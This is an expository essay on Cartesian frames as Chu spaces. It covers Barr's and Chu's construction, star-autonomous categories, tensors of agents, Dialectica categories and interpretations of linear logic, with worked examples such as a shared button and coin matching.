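Chu(W) and Chu(V) are separate categories, so a change of description is a functor between them, not an arrow in either. Stuart Armstrong developed a formalism in which such a change can be an arrow. His *“Generalised” models* lists several models of a gas, from the ideal gas laws to bouncing atoms and quantum mechanics. He wants to automate the extension of concepts, including moral ones, when one model replaces another.

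In February 2021, he translated Cartesian frames into this formalism. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of combinations of their values, and a measure Q that assigns weights, such as probabilities, to those combinations. For a frame (A, E, ·) over W, the features are the agent's option, the environment's option and the world. Each combination is a triple (*a*, *e*, *w*), and Q assigns it a positive weight exactly when *a* · *e* = *w*. Many choices of Q satisfy this condition, so one frame corresponds to many generalised models.

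A morphism (*g*, *h*) becomes a relation that holds between triples (*a*, *e*, *w*) and (*b*, *f*, *w*′) when *b* = *g*(*a*), *e* = *h*(*f*) and *w* = *w*′. A function *p* from W to V adds up the weights of the worlds it merges and is also an arrow from the refined model to the coarse one.

The main addition is Q, which covers the agent's options as well as the environment's. In the example of the walker who thinks about red or green, Armstrong suggests giving each of the eight cells a weight of 1/8, so each of the walker's four options has a probability of 1/4.

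Armstrong also argues that every morphism between frames comes from an arrow between generalised models, but his proof has a gap. Given weights for the first frame, he constructs weights for the second by giving each agent option a share of the weight of the options that *g* sends to it. When we include the two-road frame in the three-road frame, *g* sends nothing to the country road, so all of its cells get weight zero, but his definition requires them to have positive weight. If we relaxed the definition to allow zeros, Q would no longer determine which worlds the country road leads to.

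## The Chu construction and star-autonomous categories

Swapping agent and environment gives an isomorphism from Chu(W) to its opposite category. In 1975 Michael Barr went to Zürich on sabbatical to study categories that are self-dual in this way. As Barr recalls in *The Chu Construction: History of an Idea* (2006), he also wanted the arrows from one object to another to form an object of the category, and he wanted an object ⊥ such that the dual of any object A is the object of arrows from A to ⊥.

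Few known categories had both. The arrows between two finite abelian groups form a finite abelian group, but no finite group works as ⊥ for all of them. The group of rotations of a circle works as ⊥ for locally compact abelian groups, which also carry a notion of closeness. But Barr knew of no systematic way to make the arrows between two such groups into a locally compact group with the properties he wanted. By the end of the year he had a handful of examples, most of which had been difficult to build and had each needed a different method.

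### What Barr was looking for

The definition comes in three steps.

A *symmetric monoidal category* has a tensor operation, which combines any two objects A and B into an object A ⊗ B, and a unit object. Up to isomorphism, tensoring an object with the unit doesn't change it, and the order and bracketing of objects don't matter. In Set, we can take A ⊗ B to be the set of pairs A × B, with a one-element set as the unit.

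The category is *closed* if it also has an internal hom. For every B and K, this is an object B ⊸ K such that arrows from A ⊗ B to K are in natural one-to-one correspondence with arrows from A to B ⊸ K. In Set, B ⊸ K is the set of functions from B to K, and the correspondence is currying.

A closed symmetric monoidal category is *star-autonomous* if it has a dualizing object ⊥. If A* denotes A ⊸ ⊥, there is always a canonical arrow from A to A**. In Set, this arrow sends an element *a* to the function that takes *f* to *f*(*a*). The object ⊥ is dualizing if the canonical arrow is an isomorphism for every A.

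Finite-dimensional vector spaces are the standard example of a star-autonomous category. The dual of a space consists of the linear functions from it to the scalars, and taking the dual twice gives back the original space. Set has no dualizing object. If ⊥ had *n* elements and A had two, then A* would have *n*² elements and A** would have *n* to the power *n*². That is 1 if *n* is 0 or 1 and at least 16 otherwise, so it is never 2.

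### Two guesses and a master's thesis

While reading about vector spaces, Barr kept coming across pairs. A pair consists of two vector spaces E and E′ and a map that takes a vector from each and returns a complex number. His textbooks used pairs to study the many possible topologies on a dual space. Barr wondered whether the pairs could form a category of the kind he wanted. He had assumed the idea was Alexander Grothendieck's, but later traced it to George Mackey's thesis, published in 1945.

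His reasoning carries over directly to frames. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). It is natural to guess that the agent of C ⊸ D chooses a morphism from C to D, and that the agent of C ⊗ D chooses from A × B. That leaves both environments unknown. But in any star-autonomous category

C ⊗ D = (C ⊸ D*)* and C ⊸ D = (C ⊗ D*)*

up to isomorphism. By the first equation, the environment of C ⊗ D is the agent of C ⊸ D*, which chooses a morphism from C to D*. By the second, the environment of C ⊸ D is the agent of C ⊗ D*, which chooses from A × F. So each guess supplies what the other lacks.

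This argument assumes star-autonomy, so it can't prove it. Barr's student Po-Hsiang Chu needed a topic for his master's thesis at McGill University, and Barr asked him to check the details. Many were unpleasant, but they all worked. Chu finished the thesis in 1978, and it became the appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph on star-autonomous categories.

Barr had noticed that nothing in the argument depended on vector spaces, so Chu checked more than that case. As Barr puts it, the number of known examples went from six to infinity. Almost everyone, including Barr, then forgot about the subject until 1987, when Barr learned of Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic, for which star-autonomous categories provide models.

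Barr regrets not comparing his hand-built examples with Chu's sooner. When he did, he took pairs of abelian groups with a pairing into the circle group and kept only those whose pairing is non-singular, which for groups means that it has no duplicate rows or columns. These pairs form a category equivalent to a category of topological groups that includes all the locally compact ones. Barr says he doesn't know whether this is the category he had built by hand.

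### The general construction

Let 𝒱 be a closed symmetric monoidal category with pullbacks, and let *k* be any object of 𝒱. An object of Chu(𝒱, *k*) consists of two objects A and E of 𝒱 and an arrow from A ⊗ E to *k*. A morphism from (A, E) to (B, F) consists of an arrow *g* from A to B and an arrow *h* from F to E. These give two routes from A ⊗ F to *k*:

- apply *g* to get to B ⊗ F, and then use the second object's arrow to *k*;
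- apply *h* to get to A ⊗ E, and then use the first object's arrow to *k*.

The pair (*g*, *h*) is a morphism if both routes give the same arrow.

Let 𝒱 be Set and *k* be W. An object is then a pair of sets A and E with a function A × E → W, which is a Cartesian frame. The first route sends (*a*, *f*) to *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* and the second sends it to *a* · *h*(*f*), so the routes agree exactly when (*g*, *h*) is a morphism of frames. Therefore Chu(Set, W) is Chu(W).

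The internal hom requires pullbacks. In Set, the pullback of two functions from X to Z and from Y to Z is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that the functions send to the same element of Z. The morphisms between two frames automatically form a set, but for a general 𝒱 they have to form an object of 𝒱. Each *g* in A ⊸ B determines an arrow from A ⊗ F to *k*, and so does each *h* in F ⊸ E. The pullback consists of the pairs (*g*, *h*) in which *g* and *h* determine the same arrow, which for frames is the combined game.

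If *k* is a one-element set, every frame has the same world in every cell, and any two functions in the right directions form a morphism. Barr thinks someone should have discovered the construction through this trivial case. To build a self-dual category containing 𝒱, one can guess that its objects are pairs, with one object from 𝒱 and one from its opposite, and the tensor follows. The case of a general *k* then follows from this one. Barr's 1996 paper *The Chu Construction* describes the objects of Chu(𝒱, *k*) as objects of the trivial category with extra structure. For frames, this structure is an action on a pair of sets (A, E) by a fixed object M, which has a single agent option and one environment option for each world in W. The definition of an action determines everything except a function from E to the functions A → W, which is the evaluation map in curried form.

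The construction also has a universal property, which makes it less arbitrary than it may look. According to *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025), which uses the construction to study processes in physics, it is right adjoint to the operation of forgetting that a category is star-autonomous, provided that the categories involved also have pushouts (the mirror image of pullbacks). Roughly, any map from a star-autonomous category into 𝒱 that sends ⊥ to *k* passes through Chu(𝒱, *k*) in an essentially unique way.

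Other recent papers choose 𝒱 and *k* very differently. *The logic of quantum mechanics* (2025) stays close to frames, with a system's states as rows and its "effects", or possible measurement results, as columns. In *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026), the objects of 𝒱 are the formulas of a logic, with two formulas treated as equal if each implies the other, and an arrow from one formula to another means that the first implies the second. The logic has no well-behaved negation, so the construction supplies one by replacing each formula with a pair, one member for the formula and the other for its negation. The paper uses this to translate between logics, and one of the proofs it needs has a number of lines proportional to the length of the formula.

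### The tensor of two frames

Written out for frames, the tensor is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*), ⋄), where (*a*, *b*) ⋄ (*g*, *h*) = *a* · *h*(*b*) = *b* ⋆ *g*(*a*).

Here hom(C, D*) is the set of morphisms from C to D*. The last two expressions are equal because (*g*, *h*) is such a morphism.

Garrabrant interprets this as a team. Alice has the frame C and Bob has the frame D, and the team chooses what both of them do, so its options are pairs from A × B. Bob is part of Alice's environment, so an environment for the team must determine an environment for Alice once we know what Bob does. The function *h* from B to E does this. Similarly, the function *g* from A to F gives an environment for Bob once we know what Alice does. The condition on morphisms guarantees that both functions lead to the same world.

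The unit of ⊗ is the frame 1, whose agent is a bystander who only watches which world occurs. An environment option of 1 ⊗ C is a morphism from 1 to C*. These morphisms correspond one-to-one with the agent options of C*, which are the elements of E, so adding a bystander to Alice's team gives back Alice's own frame. With three people, an environment option consists of three functions, each of which takes the options of two people and returns an environment option for the third, and all three must give the same world. This description is the same whichever two people team up first, so brackets don't matter.

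The tensor makes sense only for agents who don't overlap. If we tensor the two-option umbrella frame with itself, the team can choose "umbrella" in its first role and "no umbrella" in its second. No world fits both choices, so there are no morphisms, the team has no environment options, and the result collapses to ⊤. The same happens whenever one member can guarantee something and the other can guarantee the opposite.

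### The internal hom

The formula for the internal hom is

C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F, ⋄), where (*g*, *h*) ⋄ (*a*, *f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* = *a* · *h*(*f*).

The agent of C ⊸ D picks an interface through which C's agent will play D's game. Its environment picks what C's agent does and what D's environment does. Garrabrant compares C ⊸ D to a football team missing a player, where the environment supplies both the player and the opposition.

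There are two morphisms from the two-road frame to the three-road frame, the inclusion and the all-cloudy morphism, so the internal hom between these frames has two rows. It has 2 × 3 = 6 columns, one for each combination of a road from the first frame and weather from the second. The three columns for the highway are identical, so we can write them as one:

| | Seaside, rainy | Seaside, cloudy | Seaside, sunny | Highway, any weather |
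|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| All-cloudy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the other direction there are no morphisms, so the internal hom has nine columns and no rows, and it collapses to 0.

To check that this really is an internal hom, we have to match the morphisms from C ⊗ D to a third frame K = (P, Q, •) with the morphisms from C to D ⊸ K. Shulman (2018), in *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions*, unpacks a morphism from C ⊗ D to K into three functions:

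- *r*, from A × B to P;
- *s*, from A × Q to F;
- *t*, from B × Q to E.

They have to satisfy

*r*(*a*, *b*) • *q* = *b* ⋆ *s*(*a*, *q*) = *a* · *t*(*b*, *q*)

for every *a*, *b* and *q*. A morphism from C to D ⊸ K unpacks into the same three functions. Its forward part sends each *a* to a morphism from D to K, which consists of a function from B to P and a function from Q to F. Together, these make up *r* and *s*. Its backward part goes from B × Q to E, and this is *t*. The equations are the same too, so the two kinds of morphism differ only in how we group the arguments.

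To check that ⊥ is a dualizing object, recall that it is a single column containing every world once. Call its one environment option *j*, so that *w* together with *j* produces *w*. The agent of C ⊸ ⊥ chooses a morphism from C to ⊥, and there is one for each *e* in E. The environment chooses from A × {*j*}, which amounts to choosing an *a*. So C ⊸ ⊥ has a row for each *e* and a column for each *a*, with the world *a* · *e* where they meet. Up to relabelling, this is C*, and applying ⊸ ⊥ a second time transposes the matrix again and gives back C.

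In his 2020 posts, Garrabrant proves the main properties of the tensor directly. Most of these are special cases of results Chu verified in 1978.

### Alice, Bob and the button

Alice and Bob can each press a button. World 1 is the world in which someone presses it and world 0 is the world in which nobody does. They have the same frame:

| | Environment presses | Environment doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
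| Press | 1 | 1 |
| Don't press | 1 | 0 |

The tensor has four agent options. Its environment options are the pairs of functions *g*, from Alice's options to Bob's environment, and *h*, from Bob's options to Alice's environment, that satisfy *a* · *h*(*b*) = *b* ⋆ *g*(*a*) for all *a* and *b*. There are 4 × 4 = 16 candidate pairs to check.

Suppose Alice presses. Then the left side is 1 whatever Bob does. The right side therefore has to be 1 even if Bob doesn't press, which requires *g* to send "press" to "environment presses". By the same argument, *h* sends "press" to "environment presses". If neither of them presses, the equation requires *g* and *h* to send "don't press" to the same thing. They can both send it to "environment presses" or both to "environment doesn't press", and in either case the remaining equations hold. So there are exactly two morphisms:

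| | Someone else presses | Nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | 1 | 1 |
| Only Alice presses | 1 | 1 |
| Only Bob presses | 1 | 1 |
| Neither presses | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical. Merging them leaves the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the team has the same frame as each of its members, up to biextensional equivalence.

If Alice and Bob are the only people near the button, the first column shouldn't be there, because they should be able to make sure that nobody presses it. Garrabrant gives a version of this example in which the button destroys the Earth, and calls the extra column spurious.

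But no better formula could remove the extra column only when it doesn't belong. Suppose Carol can reach the button too. Alice's environment now has four options, since Bob and Carol can each press or not press. Somebody else presses in three of them, so their columns are identical, and Alice's frame is equivalent to her frame without Carol. The same is true of Bob's. The team's correct frame, however, has only the column 1, 1, 1, 0 without Carol, and also has a column of all 1s with her. An operation that takes only the two members' frames, and treats equivalent frames alike, has to give equivalent answers in both cases. The tensor keeps every environment that is consistent with what each member faces, so it includes the column of 1s whether or not Carol exists.

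One way to avoid this is to record more in the worlds. Suppose W contains four worlds, one for each combination of Alice and Bob pressing or not pressing the button. Then Alice's frame and Bob's frame fit together in only one way, so their tensor is a single column containing all four worlds. If we then forget the names and record only whether the button was pressed, the column becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, as it should. But if we forget the names before taking the tensor, we get two columns. Coarsening therefore doesn't preserve the tensor, even though it preserves morphisms and biextensional equivalence.

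The gap is larger in another of Garrabrant's examples, where Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to have a party. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, Jack faces three kinds of environment: no party, a party, and a party exactly if he votes for it. Kate faces the same three. The team of Jack and Kate should face two environments, one for each way that Luke can vote. After merging duplicates, their tensor has six, including one in which Jack's vote alone decides and one in which Kate's does. These are all the ways in which a party can depend on two votes without a vote in favour ever preventing it. Garrabrant points out that the six would be the right environments under a more unusual voting system, in which chance sometimes makes one voter a dictator, and that Jack's and Kate's own frames don't distinguish between the two systems.

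His other remedy is the sub-tensor, which keeps some or all of the tensor's columns, as long as each member's original frame can still be recovered from them. For the button, the full tensor and the single column 1, 1, 1, 0 both qualify. The column of four 1s doesn't qualify by itself, because Alice's frame contains a 0. So the button has two sub-tensors, and someone who knows whether Carol exists has to choose between them.

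### An inequality instead of an equation

In the late 1980s, Valeria de Paiva arrived at a very similar construction while studying Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, which translates arithmetic into a system of functions. An object of her *Dialectica category* over sets is a matrix of truth values. We can read it as a frame with two worlds, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The main difference is that the morphisms satisfy an implication instead of an equation. For a morphism from C to D, if C's agent gets a good world, then D's agent must too.

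The version that most resembles Chu(W) works for any suitably ordered set of worlds. It uses functions *g* and *h* in the usual directions, with the condition

*a* · *h*(*f*) ≤ *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*.

This changes some of the comparisons between drivers. Chu(W) has no morphism in either direction between a driver who always gets 5 and one who always gets 6. Now there is a morphism from the first to the second, but none back, which matches our judgement that the second driver is better off.

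De Paiva's original version is looser still, since it lets the backward function depend on the agent's option as well as on the environment's, so that *h* goes from A × F to E. Bloomfield, Jipsen and de Paiva (2026), in *Dialectica Categories over Heyting Algebras*, show how much this loosening erases. Call two objects interchangeable if there are morphisms between them in both directions. Assuming the axiom of choice, every matrix of 0s and 1s is interchangeable with every other matrix of the same kind, and there are only four kinds:

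- the agent has no options;
- the agent has options but the environment has none;
- both have options, and some row contains only 1s;
- both have options, and every row contains a 0.

Apart from the cases with an empty side, the only thing that matters is whether the agent can guarantee a good world.

The proof for the last kind uses the axiom of choice. To show that such a matrix is interchangeable with a single cell containing 0, we need a morphism to that cell. Its backward function must map each row to a column in which that row contains a 0. With infinitely many rows, this takes infinitely many choices. Bloomfield and colleagues also prove that the axiom of choice follows if there are only four kinds, so the two claims are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory. They take any family of non-empty sets and form a matrix with a row for each set and a column for each element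 of any of them, with 0 where the element belongs to the set and 1 where it doesn't. Every row contains a 0, so if there are only four kinds, there is a morphism to the single cell, and its backward function maps each set to one of its elements.

If the backward function can't depend on the agent's option, four kinds are not enough, even with the axiom of choice. In the coin-matching game, for example, every row contains a loss, so the game should be interchangeable with a single cell containing "lose". But a morphism to that cell would require a single column in which the agent loses whatever she shows, and no such column exists.

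The rest of their paper replaces sets with small ordered collections of truth values, so that readers can draw the whole category. With two truth values, the category has four objects, counting interchangeable ones once, and they form a chain. Three truth values in a chain give ten objects in a more complicated order.

Shulman set out to explain why the Chu and Dialectica constructions have such similar morphisms but such different tensors. An environment option in the Chu tensor is a pair of functions (*g*, *h*) that agree on the resulting world. The Dialectica tensor allows every pair and combines the two results. For Alice and Bob's button, with truth values combined by "and", this gives 16 environment options instead of two. They form eight different columns. In one of them, the result is 1 only if both Alice and Bob press, although either could press the button alone. The Dialectica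 tensor is a poor model of a team because Alice's and Bob's accounts of what happened no longer have to match.

Shulman solves this by first defining morphisms from several objects without using a tensor. For two objects C and D and a target K, both constructions use the functions *r*, *s* and *t* from above. The Chu construction requires the three resulting worlds to be equal. The Dialectica construction requires the results for C and D, taken together, to be at most the result for K. Equality is the special case in which this relation holds only when all three worlds are the same, so Shulman's general construction covers both. A tensor of two objects is then a single object whose outgoing ordinary morphisms correspond to the morphisms from the pair. Chu and de Paiva each add assumptions that guarantee such an object exists, but for different reasons, which is why their formulas differ.

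In a Dialectica category, some worlds rank above others, and morphisms must satisfy an inequality based on that ranking. A Cartesian frame doesn't include preferences, so no world ranks above any other, and the inequality reduces to the equation that Garrabrant uses.

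## Linear logic read in Chu spaces

Most logics let a proof use a premise as often as we like, or not at all. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, requires a proof to use each premise exactly once. This makes sense if premises stand for resources. If a euro buys a coffee, and a euro also buys a tea, it doesn't follow that one euro buys both.

Weakening is the rule for discarding a premise, and contraction is the rule for copying one. Logicians had studied logics without such rules long before Girard. According to *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, Part I*, linear logic differs from them by bringing both rules back in a controlled form, with the symbol "!" marking the premises that we may copy and discard.

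Without the two rules, "and" splits into two connectives. "Coffee ⊗ tea" means both drinks, while "coffee & tea" means one drink, chosen by the customer. A euro buys coffee & tea but not coffee ⊗ tea. "Or" also splits into two. "Coffee ⊕ tea" means one drink, determined by the vending machine. The other "or", written ⅋ and pronounced "par", has no such simple reading.

### The connectives as operations on frames

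We interpret linear logic in Chu(W) by assigning a frame to each variable and an operation on frames to each connective. The agent supplies what the formula describes and the environment receives it, so in the example the machine is the agent and the customer is the environment.

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). We write A ⊔ B for the set that contains every element of A and every element of B, with labels to keep any shared elements apart.

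| Connective | Frame | Agent options | Environment options |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation | C* | E | A |
| plus | C ⊕ D | A ⊔ B | E × F |
| with | C & D | A × B | E ⊔ F |
| tensor | C ⊗ D | A × B | morphisms from C to D* |
| par | C ⅋ D | morphisms from C* to D | E × F |
| implication | C ⊸ D | morphisms from C to D | A × F |

The frames 0, ⊤, 1 and ⊥ are the units of ⊕, &, ⊗ and ⅋ respectively. Combining a frame with the unit of an operation gives back the same frame, up to isomorphism.

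Logicians call ⊕ and & the additive connectives. On frames, ⊕ is the sum, with the evaluation map

*a* ⋄ (*e*, *f*) = *a* · *e* and *b* ⋄ (*e*, *f*) = *b* ⋆ *f*.

In the sum of two frames, viewed as games, the agent chooses which game to play and makes a move in it. The environment must have a response ready for each game. Garrabrant's example is Rebecca, who can play chess or put her plate on the board and have lunch. Her frame is the sum of a chess player's frame and a diner's frame.

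In the product C & D, the environment chooses the game and the agent needs a plan for each:

(*a*, *b*) ⋄ *e* = *a* · *e* and (*a*, *b*) ⋄ *f* = *b* ⋆ *f*.

Suppose one frame describes the umbrella's owner on a day when it is certain to rain. It has a single column, containing *ur* and *nr*. Another frame describes her on a day when it is certain to be sunny, with a single column containing *us* and *ns*. Their product is the four-option umbrella frame:

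| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in rain, umbrella in sun | *ur* | *us* |
| Umbrella in rain, none in sun | *ur* | *ns* |
| None in rain, umbrella in sun | *nr* | *us* |
| None in rain, none in sun | *nr* | *ns* |

Their sum is a single column containing all four worlds, which is ⊥. The agent now chooses the weather as well as the umbrella.

The product also gives another definition of observing. An agent can observe whether the world is in S exactly when its frame is biextensionally equivalent to a product C₀ & C₁, where every world in C₀ is in S and no world in C₁ is. This explains why the umbrella's owner counts as observing the meteor even though she was never born in that world. Adding the meteor's column to her frame is the same as taking its product with a one-cell frame containing *m*.

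A morphism from the sum C ⊕ D to a frame K consists of a morphism from C to K and one from D to K. A morphism from K to the product C & D consists of a morphism from K to C and one from K to D. Garrabrant therefore describes the agent of C ⊕ D as the weakest agent that is at least as strong as both C's and D's, and the agent of C & D as the strongest agent that is no stronger than either.

The multiplicative connectives are ⊗ and ⅋. The tensor, ⊗, is the operation Garrabrant reads as two agents working as a team, and par is its dual, C ⅋ D = (C* ⊗ D*)*. Implication is the internal hom, which equals C* ⅋ D, just as "if C then D" means "not C, or D" in ordinary logic. Par is hard to use as a model of agents because it usually has no agent options. An agent option of C ⅋ D is a morphism from C* to D. If the weather is outside the control of both C's and D's agents, for example, C's environment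 can guarantee rain and D's can guarantee sun, and no morphism can satisfy both. Garrabrant did not expect to use par very often.

### From proofs to morphisms

We interpret a proof of a conclusion K from premises C and D as a morphism from C ⊗ D to K. The trivial proof of C from C becomes the identity morphism. If one proof leads from C to D and another from D to K, we compose their morphisms. Each of the other rules also corresponds to an operation on morphisms. For instance, the rule that turns a premise into the antecedent of an implication corresponds to currying. Every proof therefore yields a morphism, by induction on the length of the proof, whichever frames we substitute for the variables, a property logicians call soundness. Robert Seely gave the general categorical account in 1989, with star-autonomous categories as models of the multiplicative connectives and categorical products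 as models of &.

Take the inference from C and C ⊸ D to D. The corresponding morphism from C ⊗ (C ⊸ D) to D has the forward function

(*a*, (*g*, *h*)) ↦ *g*(*a*).

It takes an option for C's agent and an interface from C to D, and applies the interface to the option. If C is the two-road frame and D is the three-road frame, the inclusion sends the seaside road to the seaside road, and the all-cloudy morphism sends it to the highway.

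The backward function sends each *f* in F to an environment for the team. This environment is a pair of functions, one sending *a* to (*a*, *f*) and the other sending (*g*, *h*) to *h*(*f*). The two functions form a morphism because *a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*.

### Discarding a premise

If we could always discard a premise, there would be a morphism from C ⊗ D to C for all frames C and D. Let C and D both be ⊥, the frame of an all-powerful agent, and suppose W has at least two worlds. An environment option of ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ is a morphism from ⊥ to ⊥*, which is 1. Such a morphism would require *w* = *v* for all worlds *w* and *v* in W, so none exists, and ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ has no environment options. Informally, the two agents could pick different worlds, and no environment is consistent with both choices.

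So ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ has no environment options. There is therefore no morphism from ⊥ ⊗ ⊥ to ⊥, because its backward function would have to map the one environment option of ⊥ to an environment option of ⊥ ⊗ ⊥.

We can discard a premise D exactly when there is a morphism from D to 1. Such a morphism gives one from C ⊗ D to C ⊗ 1, which is isomorphic to C. Conversely, if we can discard D alongside every C, taking C to be 1 gives a morphism from D to 1. The backward function of this morphism sends each world *w* to a column of D that contains only *w*. We can therefore discard D exactly when its environment can bring about every world, regardless of what D's agent does.

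With & in place of ⊗, D can always be discarded. The morphism from C & D to C sends (*a*, *b*) to *a* and leaves *e* unchanged. In C & D the environment chooses which game to play, and this morphism has it choose C.

### Copying a premise

Copying requires a morphism from C to C ⊗ C, and one exists for every frame whose agent has at least one option. Given any option *a*₀ in A, the forward function sends *a* to (*a*, *a*₀), and the backward function sends an environment option (*g*, *h*) of C ⊗ C to *h*(*a*₀). Both sides of the morphism condition then equal *a* · *h*(*a*₀).

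This morphism hasn't copied anything, since the second member of the team does *a*₀ whatever the agent of C chose. Real copying would send *a* to (*a*, *a*). To see why that fails, take the coin-matching game, in which the agent wins if her coin matches the other player's. Its tensor with itself has two environment options:

| | Win if the team's coins match | Win if the team's coins differ |
|---|---|---|
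| Heads, heads | win | lose |
| Heads, tails | lose | win |
| Tails, heads | lose | win |
| Tails, tails | win | lose |

If both members show whatever coin the original agent chose, they always win in the first column. The backward function would have to translate that column into an environment option of the original game in which heads and tails both win, but there is no such option. An agent who could copy her choice would have a guaranteed win that she lacks when playing alone.

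A proof that C implies C ⊗ C would have to work for any C, without relying on which options C contains. The morphism above depends on the choice of *a*₀. In the coin-matching game, *a*₀ must be heads or tails, and nothing in the game favours either, because swapping heads and tails for both players leaves the game unchanged.

No other construction that treats heads and tails alike avoids this problem. In every column of the original game, exactly one of heads and tails wins, so a morphism to the tensor must make the team's coins match for exactly one of the agent's two options. If a construction treats heads and tails alike, the coins match for both options or for neither. The coin-matching game does have eight morphisms to its tensor with itself, but they all treat the two sides of the coin differently.

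A proof therefore corresponds to a family of morphisms rather than a single one, with one morphism for each assignment of frames to the variables. These morphisms must all be constructed in the same way.

The product again has the required morphism, which goes from C to C & C. It sends *a* to (*a*, *a*) and translates an environment option from either copy into the same option of C. Copying is possible here because only one of the two games is played.

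One suitable definition of "!" gives !C the same agent options as C but lets its environment choose any function from A to W. For the coin-matching game, this adds a column in which the agent always wins and one in which she always loses. Copying is no longer blocked, because every column of the team's frame now has a translation. The constant functions provide the columns needed for discarding.

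A morphism from !C to D is determined by its forward function, which can be any function from A to B. Girard discovered linear logic through a closely parallel observation. According to *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, Part I*, he was studying a model of a programming calculus when he noticed that the calculus's ordinary function type A → B decomposes into (!A) ⊸ B.

### Full completeness

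By soundness, every proof gives a family of morphisms. Conversely, *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces* (Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues, 1999) shows that every uniform family comes from a proof, for formulas built from variables with negation, ⊗ and ⅋, and for frames over two worlds, 0 and 1. Implication is included because we can define it from negation and ⅋. The result does not cover the units, the additive connectives or "!".

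The theorem depends on how we define "uniform". Devarajan and colleagues use a condition called binary logicality, which compares frames through relations. A relation between C and D links some options in A with options in B, and some in E with options in F. Whenever it links *a* with *b* and *e* with *f*, we require *a* · *e* = *b* ⋆ *f*. A morphism is the special case in which the links form a function from A to B and a function from F to E. Each connective extends from frames to these relations. A family is logical if it always sends linked options to linked options.

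Dinaturality, an earlier condition, tests a family only against morphisms. Pratt had shown in 1997 that this is enough when each variable occurs only once with each sign, roughly once as a premise and once as a conclusion. It isn't enough for (P ⊸ P) ⊸ (P ⊸ P). This formula has only one proof, which returns the given map from P to P unchanged, because a linear proof can't copy the map by applying it twice or discard it by returning the identity regardless. But Pratt found another dinatural family for the formula that corresponds to no proof, and logicality rules that family out.

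Under the stronger condition, logical families correspond one-to-one with proofs, if we count two proofs as the same when they differ only in inessential details such as the order of steps. For example, (P ⊗ P) ⊸ (P ⊗ P) has two proofs, one that keeps the two premises in order and one that swaps them. So of all the ways to choose a morphism from C ⊗ C to itself for every frame C, only two are logical.

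The proof uses coherence spaces, Girard's first model of linear logic. A coherence space is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher had shown how to turn one into a frame over {0, 1}. The agent picks a set of points that are all joined to each other, and the environment picks a set in which no two points are joined. The two sets share at most one point, and the world is 1 if they share one and 0 if they don't. Morphisms between these frames correspond exactly to the maps between the coherence spaces.

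Full completeness was already known for coherence spaces, but for a slightly more permissive logic that adds the MIX rule, which lets us infer C ⅋ D from C ⊗ D. This rule fails for frames. If C is the frame for certain rain and D the frame for certain sun, then C ⊗ D has four agent options and C ⅋ D has none, so there is no forward function from C ⊗ D to C ⅋ D.

Devarajan and colleagues therefore use the result for coherence spaces to assign each logical family a proof that might use MIX, and then show that the proof doesn't use it. The second step uses the earlier frame in which a handshake happens only if both sides offer. Let 1 be the world with a handshake and 0 the world without one. Suppose a family leads from several premises to a single variable, and replace every variable with the handshake frame.

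Each premise then has two agent options, and only one of them can result in a 1. If any premise takes the other option, the row contains only 0s. A morphism can send such a row only to another row of 0s, so the conclusion is "don't offer". If every premise takes the option that can result in a 1, logicality forces the conclusion to be "offer". Changing any one premise therefore changes the conclusion, so the proof uses all its premises. This proves the theorem for formulas made of tensors joined by par, and an induction extends it to the rest.

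The theorem covers only two of the four binary additive and multiplicative connectives, so it does not give a complete logic of choice situations. It leaves out the product that Garrabrant uses to define observation. *Concurrent Games and Full Completeness*, by Abramsky and Melliès, proves full completeness with the additives included, but for a game model instead of Chu spaces.

### Lafont and Streicher's games

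Lafont and Streicher presented their translation in *Games semantics for linear logic* (1991). They define a game over a set K as a set of strategies, a set of "co-strategies" for the opponent, and a function that assigns an element of K to each pair. This is a Cartesian frame over K, described as a two-player game 29 years before Garrabrant's posts. Their category of games, GAME_K, is Chu(K).

We can think of the elements of K as payoffs only loosely, because the definition doesn't specify which elements a player prefers. The same is true of the outcome functions that game theorists use when they leave out preferences. Each player makes just one choice, which may be a complete strategy for a longer game. Garrabrant's account is the same in these respects.

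The two accounts differ mainly in how they use the set of outcomes. Lafont and Streicher vary K to capture different kinds of mathematical object. With K = {0, 1} they get coherence spaces. With K a field of numbers, they can represent a vector space by taking vectors as strategies and linear functions as co-strategies, so that each entry is the value of a function at a vector. Garrabrant usually fixes the set of worlds W and asks which properties of the world an agent controls and which it observes. Those questions make sense for any K, but there is little reason to ask them when K is a set of scalars.

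The players also have different roles. For Lafont and Streicher, a game gives the meaning of a formula, and the opponent represents the ways the formula might be tested or used. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the environment includes the weather and other people, whether or not they oppose the agent.

The games that later logicians studied are less like frames. *A Tale of Additives and Concurrency* suggests that the first paper on game semantics in the modern sense was a 1992 paper by Samson Abramsky and Radha Jagadeesan. The journal version, *Games and full completeness for multiplicative linear logic* (1994), interprets formulas as games and proofs as winning strategies. Its full completeness theorem is for the logic with the MIX rule, so its games allow an inference that fails for frames.

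A frame has no notion of winning and doesn't record the individual moves in a strategy. Abramsky (2018) makes a related point about physics in *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems*, where he says that Chu spaces lack "extension in time". They can represent the answer to one question about a system, but not what happens to the system afterwards, when someone may want to ask another.

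### Subagents and linear implication

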